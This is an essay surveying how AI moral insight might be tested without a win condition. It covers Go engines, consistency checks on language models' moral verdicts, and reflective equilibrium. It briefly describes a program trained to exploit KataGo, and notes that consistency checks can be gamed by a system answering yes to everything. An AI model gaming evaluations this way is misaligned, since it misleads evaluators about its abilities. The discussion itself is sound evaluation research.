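# Substitutes for a Win Condition in Testing AI Moral Insight

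## What winning settles in Go and chess, and what is missing in ethics

A *moral insight* here is a moral claim that people have not already accepted and that is correct, or better justified than what they now believe. Developers usually test an AI system by scoring its outputs against *ground truth*, the correct answers to a set of questions, but nobody has such answers for disputed moral questions. Philosophers and AI researchers have therefore looked at other evidence: whether a system's answers are consistent and coherent, whether it predicts people's judgments on new cases, whether separate reasoners agree, whether a claim survives debate, what happens when people act on it, and how good the reasoner's record is. Each is a *signal*, meaning anything measurable that someone offers as evidence that a moral claim is correct.

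Go and chess have a *win condition*, a rule that settles who won regardless of what the players or spectators think of the moves. Programs for both games have found moves that experts thought were mistakes, and the experts changed their minds because the programs won.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's. Players were taught that a stone that far in concedes too much secure territory along the edge. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, in a statement reproduced by History of Information. Demis Hassabis (2026), a co-founder of DeepMind,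 recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo win.

The win in game two showed only that AlphaGo's moves in that game, taken together, were good enough to beat Lee. It did not prove that the move itself was good, since a strong player can blunder and still win. The case for the move grew stronger as AlphaGo won the match 4–1 and its successors kept winning. No one counted the board in game two. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, all five games ended by resignation, so the formal result of game two rested on Lee's opinion that he had lost. But it was against Lee's interest to concede, and if he had doubted that he was beaten, he could have played on until the board was counted under the rules.

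### What professionals learned, and how researchers knew it was better

If the programs' moves were better, people who studied them should have improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked for this improvement in more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They scored every move with KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human. For each position, KataGo chose a move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The human move's quality score is 100% minus the difference, so a move rated three percentage points below KataGo's gets 97%.

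The quality of human play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began departing from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it produced an opening sequence absent from all earlier games in the data. Before the strong programs arrived, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones, other things equal; afterwards the gap shrank by 0.52 points, to almost nothing. Memorization explains only part of the rise in quality, which remained when the researchers excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also remained in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line, where a memorized sequence would have run out.

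The measure is circular, because a player who comes to play like KataGo will score well with KataGo whether or not the new moves are better. The score is credible because KataGo's own record of wins is still formidable. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1, but he started each game with a handicap worth about 18 points in his favor. Frank Lantz (2026) discusses the match with the Go teacher Nate Morse in *go lives*.

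Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, partly avoided the circularity. They used another strong program, Leela Zero, to score 749,190 moves by 1,241 Go professionals in games from 2015 through 2019. Over the first thirty moves, the professionals' choices had averaged 2.47 percentage points below the program's best move in estimated chance of winning. After a superhuman program was publicly released in February 2017, the gap narrowed by 0.756 points, or 30.5%. An earlier program weaker than the professionals, Crazy Stone, had produced no such gain.

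Choi and colleagues then examined game results. Players under 27, who took up the programs more readily, had won 53.1% of their games against older professionals before the release and won 58.5% after it. In a regression with controls, the advantage shrank to 2.4 points, and better moves accounted for about 19% of it. The link is modest, and the researchers had no data on which individuals trained with a program, but it connects the program's ratings of moves to wins, which are determined independently of those ratings.

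The evidence from chess is smaller and depends more on the machine. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether top players could learn concepts found only in the program. They used convex optimization to find vectors inside the network that represent chess concepts. They gave four grandmasters puzzles illustrating these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's play, and then tested them on new puzzles. All four did better at the end than at the start. The study had only four players and no untaught group for comparison, so some of the gain may be from practice.

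The "correct" move in these puzzles was the one AlphaZero chose. One of the grandmasters disputed a move that the study counted as best. The puzzle score could not settle that disagreement, because answers were scored against AlphaZero's choice. But in chess, one can investigate the disagreement by playing out the position many times with each move and seeing which wins more. Schut and colleagues used self-play to check positions.

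### Five properties of a win condition

All three studies rely on winning, though only indirectly, at one or two steps removed. A win has five properties that make it useful as a test, and any signal proposed for ethics can be checked against them.

- Independence from opinion. The rules count territory in Go and look for checkmate in chess, and the outcome is the same whether the spectators admired the moves or laughed at them.
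- A definite verdict. Every finished game has a result that needs no interpretation. In modern Go the player who moves second receives compensation that includes half a point, so ties cannot occur; chess has draws, but nobody argues over what a draw was.
- Cheap repetition. AlphaGo played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and with enough games luck averages out. For two evenly matched sides the standard error of a measured win rate over *n* games is √(0.25/*n*), which comes to 5 percentage points after 100 games and half a point after 10,000. A difference of two or three points between moves is invisible in a five-game match and quite plain in a run of ten thousand.
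- The power to vindicate a move experts rejected. Because the rule takes no account of reputation, a move can go in with every expert against it and come out well.
- Resistance to gaming. To game a test is to score well on it without having the quality it was meant to detect. A Go player gains nothing from eloquence, or from guessing what the referee would like to see.

The fourth property matters most for moral insight, and it depends on the others. If experts gave the verdict, or if persuasion could change it, a move's vindication would show only that opinion had shifted.

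A program's wins also give people reason to take its moves seriously without understanding them. Michelle Kim reported in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026) that top professionals do not understand all of the programs' moves. They study the moves anyway because the programs win.

### Where winning falls short as a test

A win is a verdict on the whole game and doesn't show how good each move was. AlphaGo won the fifth game against Lee after an early move that Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) says "looked like a mistake" but might have been creative and effective. The win was compatible with either reading. Credit is easier to assign when a single move turns a game around, as Lee's 78th move seemed to do in the fourth game, the only one he won. Google DeepMind's page on AlphaGo gives that move, too, odds of 1 in 10,000. Even there, the judgment that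 this move turned the game around comes from later analysis, not from the result.

Playing a position out many times isolates the effect of a move, but the result depends on who is playing. In the conversation with Lantz, Morse describes KataGo's handicap mode as an example. Its developers trained one version of the program against copies that searched fewer continuations, and that version picks aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will probably fail to refute. The same moves might be poor against an equal. Go has a solution in principle, because every position in a finite game without chance or hidden information has a definite value under perfect play. Lantz suspects that no physically possible computer could work it out. So there is a fact about which move is best, but the practical test measures only how often a move wins against the opponents it faced. Engines' estimates are even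 less direct evidence of the best move, and chess engines sometimes rate equivalent positions differently.

A long record of wins can also hide a serious weakness. Researchers at MIT, UC Berkeley and the Fund for Alignment Research trained a program solely to defeat KataGo. DeepLearning.AI's *Champion Model Is No Go* reports that it won with moves a middling human could counter, by luring KataGo into concluding too early that it had won and ending the game at the wrong moment. The win condition still worked, because it gave the game to the side that had won under the rules. But the result shows that a program can beat everyone else and still misjudge some positions. Inferring good judgment from wins is probably safe for positions from ordinary professional games, so the finding doesn't undermine the studies of Go players, but it is less reliable for positions an adversary has sought out.

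### Why a moral claim has no result behind it

An AI system might claim that people who will live three centuries from now have as strong a claim on public money as people alive today. Most governments do not act on this view. If one did, economists could measure the effects on incomes, health and the climate, but no one could tell from those measurements alone whether the policy was right. Judging that also requires a rule for weighing present people against future ones, and the AI's claim is about what that rule should be.

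Go's rule for winning is a stipulation that players accept by sitting down to play, and nobody thinks the rulebook could be wrong about what counts as winning. A philosopher can likewise stipulate that the morally correct act is the one that produces the most happiness, and then score acts by that rule. But that stipulation is itself a contested moral claim, and an opponent who thinks rights matter more can reject it without misunderstanding anything.

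Scoring a system on how well it matches the verdicts of ethicists, or of a representative public, is a reasonable test of whether it has learned ordinary morality. It cannot test moral insight, because an insight is by definition a claim people have not yet accepted, so it would be scored as an error. If DeepMind had graded AlphaGo only on its resemblance to human play, a move that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing would have counted as one of its worst. Better human answers help somewhat, such as considered judgments, which people make with adequate information, time and calm and without a personal stake. But these are still opinions, and the first property of a win is that it does not depend on opinions.

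### What "correct" could mean

The practical difficulty is that no test settles whether a moral judgment is correct. An older and more basic question is whether there is anything for such a judgment to be correct about. Metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the status of moral claims, offers three broad families of answers, and the same signal of moral insight carries very different weight under each.

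A signal *S* is evidence for a claim *C* if *S* is more likely when *C* is correct than when it is not, and the evidence is stronger the higher the ratio P(*S* | *C*) / P(*S* | not *C*). In Go, researchers can estimate such ratios by taking the moves an engine prefers, playing thousands of games, and seeing how often the preference goes with winning. In ethics, they would need a set of moral claims whose correctness is already beyond dispute, and even then a signal that worked on these easy cases might not work on the disputed ones. The metaethical positions also differ on what *C* is, and so on what could raise the ratio.

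Moral realists hold that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, including what anyone would think after long reflection. A realist can therefore allow that everyone might reason flawlessly from their starting points and still be wrong. On this view, ethics is like Go would be if correct moves existed but no one could play a game to test them, so all evidence about the moral facts is indirect. Agreement among many careful reasoners supports a claim only to the extent that something connects their judgments to the moral facts, and a realist has to say what that connection is. Shared upbringing, or shared training data in the case of AI systems, could produce the same agreement without any such connection.

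Constructivist and ideal-observer views tie correctness to a point of view. For a constructivist, a moral claim is correct if a suitable procedure of reasoning would produce it, for example if people would accept it after ideal reflection. For an ideal-observer theorist, it is correct if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it. On both views, a good prediction of what people would conclude with more information and time is evidence about what makes the claim correct, whereas for a realist it is evidence about people. But correctness then depends on what people would think under ideal conditions, which nobody has observed, even though it does not depend on what they think now. Two people might also reflect ideally and reach different conclusions. A constructivist must then either accept that a claim can be correct for one and not for the other, or add something to the procedure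 that makes them agree, and that addition will need its own defence.

Philosophers in the remaining family deny that there is a moral fact to find. Error theorists, of whom J. L. Mackie is the best known, think that moral claims are meant to describe such facts but that there are none, so no claim that something is wrong or obligatory is ever true. If they are right, no signal can be evidence that such a claim is true. Expressivists think that moral claims mainly express attitudes or plans. They can still call an attitude "correct" as a way of endorsing it, and they can treat a signal as a reason to revise one. For example, a person who learns that her attitudes clash, or that they rest on a false belief about animals or foreigners, has grounds to change them. On this view, a moral claim can still meet the second half of the definition of moral insight, "better justified than what people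 now believe", even if there is no independent fact for it to match.

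## Checking whether an AI's moral answers contradict one another

A *consistency check* tests whether a system's answers to related moral questions can all be correct together. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer to any of the questions, which makes the method attractive in ethics. The check relies on the principle that two contradictory moral claims cannot both be correct, which philosophers with very different metaethical views accept. A realist would say that at least one of the claims is false, while an expressivist would say that nobody can sensibly hold the attitudes that both claims express.

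### The general scheme

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out the general form of such a test. They had in mind systems so capable that people can no longer grade their answers one by one. The tester takes some questions x₁, …, xₙ, whose correct answers y₁, …, yₙ nobody knows, and finds a relation *P* among the questions that guarantees a relation *Q* among the correct answers:

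if *P*(x₁, …, xₙ), then *Q*(y₁, …, yₙ).

The tester then searches for questions that stand in relation *P* where the model's answers break *Q*. Correct answers never break *Q*, so at least one of them must be wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

For example, a forecaster who gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage has made a mistake, because a team must get through the group stage to win the cup. The first number may be too high, the second too low, or both. One such pair proves an error, but finding none doesn't prove that the forecasts are right, however many pairs are checked.

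Fluri and colleagues tried the scheme on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1, a loss for the player to move, to +1, a win. The researchers compared its ratings of positions that should be rated the same. They swapped the two sides' pieces, rotated or reflected boards where direction doesn't matter, and compared ratings before and after a player's only legal move or the move Leela recommended. These checks can expose a mistake about a single position, which a win can't do. The last column of the table gives the share of tests in which two ratings differed by more than a quarter of the scale.

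| Check | Positions | Gap over 0.05 | Gap over 0.25 | Gap over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large gaps were rare, but they still appeared in about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now force checkmate. The researchers found up to nine times as many failures when they used a genetic algorithm to search for them instead of sampling positions at random. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

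Leela remained a superhuman player throughout. A few inconsistencies per thousand positions are evidence about those positions but only weak evidence about who would win a match.

### Irrelevance is a moral judgment

In chess, the step from *P* to *Q* follows from the rules. Fluri and colleagues also tested bail decisions, where the step depends on the judgment that a worse record shouldn't help a suspect. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, the records of 1,560 real suspects, along with versions altered to be plainly better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one, such as one with an added crime.

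Almost everyone will agree that something has gone wrong in those 78 cases, but that judgment rests on the normative premise that a worse criminal record never strengthens the case for bail. Although the premise is very safe, a tester who rejected it would find no error.

The simplest moral check assumes that if two cases differ only in something morally irrelevant, the correct verdicts are the same. Suppose a system answers that a city must pay to rescue ten of its own residents from a flood, but need not pay the same sum to rescue ten people abroad. These answers contradict each other only if nationality makes no moral difference here. A cosmopolitan will conclude that the system failed the check, while someone who believes in special duties to fellow citizens will consider both answers correct.

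Many candidate moral insights are claims that a difference people care about is morally irrelevant, or that one they ignore is relevant. If the tester takes the list of irrelevant differences from current opinion, a system that correctly notices an overlooked difference will fail the consistency check.

Researchers end up making moral judgments even when they try to avoid it. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional passages or pictures, such as a description of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before unrelated moral questions. Unpleasant passages made one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, over 30% less likely on average to choose the rule-following action in clear-cut cases. GPT-4.1, the only large model they tested, showed no significant shift when it judged other people's conduct. To build the set,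 the researchers removed by hand any passage about something like a death in the family, a sensible step that relied on their moral judgment that grief might excuse a person from ordinary duties.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) includes a harder case. A man on Reddit describes asking his girlfriend whether she was sure she wanted caffeinated tea, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. She felt judged. He ends by asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of four models blamed no one. After the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The events he described were the same, but a friend hearing the story might reasonably take his self-assurance as a clue to how he had spoken to her. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept edits of this type apart from the rest because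 a changed verdict could be a fair response to new evidence or a reaction to rhetoric.

Using negation to test for contradictions requires care. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas in the forms "They should do it" and "They should not do it". The two statements cannot both be correct, but both can be incorrect, because the action may be optional. The four smallest models agreed with "should" only 24% of the time and disagreed with "should not" 77% of the time, so they mostly rejected both. That could be a coherent position, but human coders found an explicit judgment that the action was permissible in only 1 of 198 responses. Elkins and Chun are therefore probably right to blame the framing, although people had to read the responses to establish this.

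### Yes, no and doing nothing

On any moral theory, whether an act is wrong doesn't depend on whether it is listed second or labelled (B). Yet language models have often failed checks that vary only such details. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' responses. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral views of language models, which had relied on one presentation of the options, could not be accepted.

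*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four chatbots of the time with samples of 285, 474 and 491 people on realistic dilemmas. One of its studies adapted everyday quarrels from Reddit and asked about each in opposite ways, in effect "am I wrong to do this?" and "am I wrong not to?". A respondent with a settled view should answer yes to one and no to the other. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points, with the models leaning toward "no".

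Cheung and colleagues also reported an *omission bias*, a preference for leaving things as they are. In problems about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

The yes–no result shows an error without relying on moral theory, but the omission result does not show one by itself. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so they can accept a verdict that changes when the same outcome comes about through inaction. They might not defend a change as large as this one, but calling all of it a bias means rejecting their view. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more generally that choosing which cognitive biases to remove from a model is itself an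 ethical decision.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version tuned to be a chatbot showed both biases strongly. Neither the untuned version nor one tuned on data from psychology experiments did. Training the model to give answers that people rate highly had apparently introduced the biases and made it less consistent.

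### Separating a stance from the form of the answer

Flipping a question to check for contradictions can give misleading results. In an ordinary yes/no question, the word "yes", the verdict it expresses and its position on the page go together. If the model's answer fails to flip when it should, any of the three may be the cause. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated them in 1.35 million trials using twenty dilemmas from psychology. The trials covered ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

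The basic calculation is short. Take one course of action in a dilemma. Let p₊ be the chance that the model endorses it when endorsing means saying "yes", and p₋ the chance when endorsing means saying "no". Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

The score z estimates the model's stance, and b measures its tendency to say "yes". Each effect cancels out of the other measure. A model that endorses the action 90% of the time when endorsing it means saying "yes" and 50% of the time when endorsing it means saying "no" has z = 0.4 and b = 0.4, so it leans toward both the action and the word "yes". A model that always says "no" has z = 0 and b = −1, and its answers contain no information about the dilemma.

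Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off said no to almost everything. Its overall bias was −0.91, of which Huang traced −0.70 to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position on the page. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, had an overall bias of only −0.08 without reasoning, too small to distinguish from zero. An auditor who only flipped the question would have passed it. Huang then replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B, and independently varied the labels, their order and the wording of the question. In this test, Luna had a pull of +0.42 toward whichever answer affirmed the proposition, the largest of its kind in the study. In the yes/no format, a pull toward affirming and a pull toward the word "no" can offset each other, and flipping the question can't reveal either.

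Longer reasoning reduced some of these effects but did not change others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall bias shrank by 0.70. Luna's overall bias stayed at about −0.08, but its hidden tendency toward affirmation fell from 0.42 to 0.22. The ordinary check did not detect this tendency and would not have detected its decline.

Huang dropped the answer format and had the models state a decision in their own words, which a separate model then classified. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the responses, and whenever both judged that a response took a side, they agreed on which side. These free-text decisions also correlated with the stances that Huang had measured with rating scales, with a median correlation of 0.87. Much of the inconsistency on these dilemmas therefore comes from the questionnaire, and the models' stances are fairly stable, at least on twenty well-known cases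 that they may have seen in training.

### Retold quarrels and simulated jobs

Real questions contain more detail than textbook dilemmas, so more things can influence a model's answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked four models released in 2024 and 2025 for verdicts on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. They then rewrote the posts and asked again.

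Removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail flipped 7.5% of verdicts. The edits may have contributed almost nothing to this, because the models gave inconsistent verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases when shown exactly the same post three times. Retelling the post from another point of view, as a plain first-person account or in the third person, flipped 24.3%, well above that range. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that every one preserved the core of the conflict. Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it also changed 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts.

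Small rewrites changed a model's verdict 54.0% of the time when it had originally blamed no one, but 8.9% of the time when it had blamed the other person in the story. Some of the inconsistency thus reflects close calls, where a slight change in wording is enough to change the verdict and a human judge might also waver.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, an AI system monitors an industrial plant where a chemical leak is developing. An engineer asks it to enter the code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of severity and ran each combination 100 times. They checked the model's choices for consistency without saying which choice was right. The choices had to stay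 the same across paraphrases and move in only one direction as the stakes rose, so a model could switch once at some threshold but could not switch back.

None of nine frontier models met the conditions in all three jobs. Although the range of situations is narrow, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by as much as 99 percentage points, nearly a complete reversal. Doing well in one job did not predict doing well in another.

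*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons between answers given within one ethical school. This is the most quotable figure in the literature, but also one of the weakest. The study collected 108 responses from three models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The 78% comes from a single scenario, about lying to a dying mother with dementia who asks for her late husband, where 7 of 9 pairs of answers contradicted each other. Across all four scenarios, the rate was 25% for prompts in the style of duty-based ethics and 22% for utilitarian prompts.

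Their prompts also differ in more than wording. In one, they state that the lie violates a universal duty and ask whether this is morally correct. In another, they state that telling the truth would put a rigid rule above a vulnerable person, and ask the same thing. The two prompts are therefore about different acts, and each includes its own argument. In their worked example, one answer bases the choice on motivations and consequences, and the other on weighing honesty against harm. The researchers treat this as an inconsistency because the two statements "do not completely align", but both could easily be correct.

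### How much a pass is worth

A system that passes the consistency check may still give wrong answers. Ten moral cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. Suppose the check requires cases 1 and 2 to get the same answer, and likewise 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. Each of these equivalences halves the number of sets that pass, leaving 2⁶ = 64. At most one of the 64 is right about all ten cases. If one of the equivalences is a moral mistake, there may be no fully correct set among them, because it may be one of the 960 that the check rejected.

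The set of answers that is wrong about all ten cases also passes, because reversing every answer keeps equal answers equal. A set with nine right answers, however, fails if its one mistake is in any of the four pairs. More checks of this kind cannot fix the problem, because ten cases allow at most nine independent equivalences, and two opposite sets of answers would still pass all nine. To choose between them, the tester needs the correct verdict on at least one case, but the check was supposed to work without any correct verdicts.

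How much a pass should raise confidence in a system depends on how the system produced its answers. If it tossed a coin for each, it had a 1 in 16 chance of passing, so a pass raises the chance that it is right about everything from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 64. But capable systems don't answer at random, and a system that applies a rule that ignores the differences between the paired cases will pass every time, whether the rule is good or bad. Among such systems, right and wrong ones pass equally often, so a pass is no evidence that a system's answers are right.

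### Training a model to argue well

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on whether moral judgment improves when training makes a model more consistent. The three Google DeepMind researchers rewarded a model for good moral arguments, hoping it would come to make better moral judgments. As a by-product, the reward made the model more consistent.

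Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, was trained on dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. A larger model extracted 185 candidates, and a logic solver kept the 156 in which a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. For each case, Gemma received one of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics, and wrote eight answers from that standpoint. It then compared every pair of its answers for the quality of the argument, in both orders, which makes 56 comparisons per prompt. If its preference depended on which answer came first, the pair counted as a tie. Training then made the winning kinds of answer more likely.

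On arguments that people had already rated, the judge picked the human favorite in 78.5% of the pairs where it gave a stable preference. After training the model, the researchers tested it on three existing benchmarks: moral dilemmas with two options, posts asking for everyday advice, and fables whose moral it had to pick.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the two options change places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
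| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party narrates | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Order-dependent flips fell by more than half, and the model gave its advice far more directly, using "must" and "should" more and "because" and "though" less. It was about as likely as before to tell both sides of a quarrel that they were right. It got slightly worse at the fables, dropping 3.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval (1.5 to 4.8 points) excludes zero.

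De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues count siding with the narrator as a failure of validity, but it is also a failure of consistency, since the two parties to a quarrel cannot both be simply in the right. Their findings therefore partly show that a model can improve on one consistency check without improving on another. Fluri and colleagues had found something similar in forecasting. When they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the share of serious contradictions between a question and its negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while serious disagreements between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

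The fables are therefore the only measure in the table with an outside answer key, and they are an imperfect measure. The benchmark accepts a single moral for each fable, and finding it takes reading comprehension as well as moral judgment. The experiment also used one small model and trained each version once, though the result recurred in two variants, one with invented dilemmas in place of literary ones and one in which training also acted on the model's private reasoning. This is enough to make a rise in consistency alone poor evidence of better moral judgment. A simpler intervention, putting four well-chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt, gave an even more lopsided outcome. Flips fell to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%, but the model now accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

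Coherence does sometimes lead models toward the answer key. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, had models label moral questions without human supervision, using an algorithm that searches for the most coherent set of labels. Models fine-tuned on these labels matched or outperformed models fine-tuned on human labels. But the benchmarks' answer keys record ordinary human moral judgments. Models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so looking for the most coherent pattern in what they have learned is a good way to recover common opinion.

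### What a failure is good for

A failed check is still informative. If a system makes a surprising moral claim but drops it when the options switch order, it has no settled claim to assess. Libert and colleagues describe their conditions as a floor that a system must meet before its moral views are worth asking about, and that seems the right use. The flips that Huang and others measured are defects in systems that people already consult for advice.

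How to fix an inconsistency is less obvious. The bail model could pass the check by granting bail to both versions of the suspect or by denying it to both. Deciding which answer to give up requires judging which is better supported. The best-known method for this is reflective equilibrium, which involves adjusting principles and judgments about particular cases to fit each other.

Of the five properties of a win, consistency checks most closely match easy repetition. Huang ran more than a million trials without anyone having to grade the morality of the answers. Failing a check is also a definite result, provided that everyone accepts the premise linking *P* to *Q*, but passing one doesn't show whether the answers are correct.

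The order of the options and the choice of labels are irrelevant on any view of ethics, so checks that vary only these don't depend on moral opinion, but they also test nothing of moral interest. People disagree about whether nationality, distance, or the difference between acting and refraining matters morally, so a check that varies one of these is only as reliable as the tester's judgment about whether it matters.

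This check is easy to game. A system that answers yes to everything satisfies every equivalence in the ten-case example. Testers can add questions whose answers must differ and keep the questions secret, but a system that follows a simple bad rule will still pass.

A consistency check can do almost nothing to vindicate a claim that experts reject. At most, it can expose an inconsistency in the experts' own views. If ethicists accept that two cases are alike but judge them differently, an AI system can point this out, and they will have to admit that they are wrong somewhere. But if the system adds that their verdict on the first case is the mistaken one, the check can't confirm this, because the ethicists could also restore consistency by changing their verdict on the second.

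## Whether a coherent set of moral beliefs is likelier to be true

Moral beliefs are *coherent* when they are consistent and also support one another, as when a principle explains several judgments about particular cases and those judgments count in the principle's favor. The usual method for reaching coherence is *reflective equilibrium*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

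### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* that Nelson Goodman first proposed the method in the 1950s to explain what justifies rules of inference. People keep a rule if it agrees with the inferences they accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls brought the idea into ethics and named it reflective equilibrium. In his version, a person starts with her considered judgments and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she changes one of them, and she continues until they agree.

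Suppose someone believes that one should always save the greater number of people. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and she judges that she may divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. But she also judges that she may not push a man off a footbridge into its path, although this too would kill one person and save five. She can make her principle fit both judgments by adding an exception for cases where saving the greater number means using someone as a mere tool.

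She can instead revise her judgment about the footbridge. Peter Singer argued that people recoil from pushing because they evolved among threats of close-up violence, whereas killing by throwing a switch became possible only recently. He saw no moral importance in that difference. If she is convinced, she will keep the original principle and accept that pushing is permissible. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, an essay on giving AI systems values, considers both revisions and then questions the principle on the same evolutionary grounds. The urge to help as many people as possible may also have evolved, because those who helped others got help in return.

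In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles to her initial judgments and makes only minor corrections. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Rawls favored the wide version but doubted that anyone could ever complete it. Singer's argument belongs to the wide version because it relies on a theory of human evolution.

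He also proposed discarding judgments that people make hesitantly. But someone with far-right views might feel only a faint pull toward equality, and the rule would remove the judgment that could have corrected those views. People may well be hesitant about a moral insight when they first start to reach it.

### A score for coherence

For decades, philosophers described reflective equilibrium mostly in metaphors. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the narrow version into a computer model. It has a fixed pool of sentences and a list of which sentences imply which others. An agent's *commitments*, C, are the sentences she accepts, and these may contain hidden contradictions. Her *theory*, T, is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. If C₀ stands for her initial commitments, the score of her position is

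Z = a × account(C, T) + s × systematicity(T) + f × faithfulness(C, C₀),

where the weights a, s and f are zero or more and add up to 1.

*Account* measures how well the theory fits the agent's commitments. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the agent doesn't accept. *Systematicity* is high when a few principles imply many sentences. *Faithfulness* falls when the agent abandons or denies something she believed at the start, but adding new beliefs doesn't lower it.

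The program first holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the best score. It then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the best score, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues proved that the score never falls and that the process always ends.

In their example, the pool has seven sentences and their negations. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. One agent begins by accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5, which cannot all be true. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, she ends up with sentence 1 as her only principle and gives up sentence 2. Sentence 1 explains three of her initial beliefs, while sentence 2 explains only one besides itself.

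The program improves on a consistency check, which could not have shown her which belief to give up. But it dropped sentence 2 because that sentence fitted badly with her other beliefs, and sentence 2 may have been the true one. The program would likely drop a moral insight at first for the same reason, since the insight conflicts with much of what people already accept.

Another agent starts with sentences 3 to 7. Sentences 1 and 2 organize her beliefs equally well, so two final positions tie for the best score, and the program reaches one or the other by chance.

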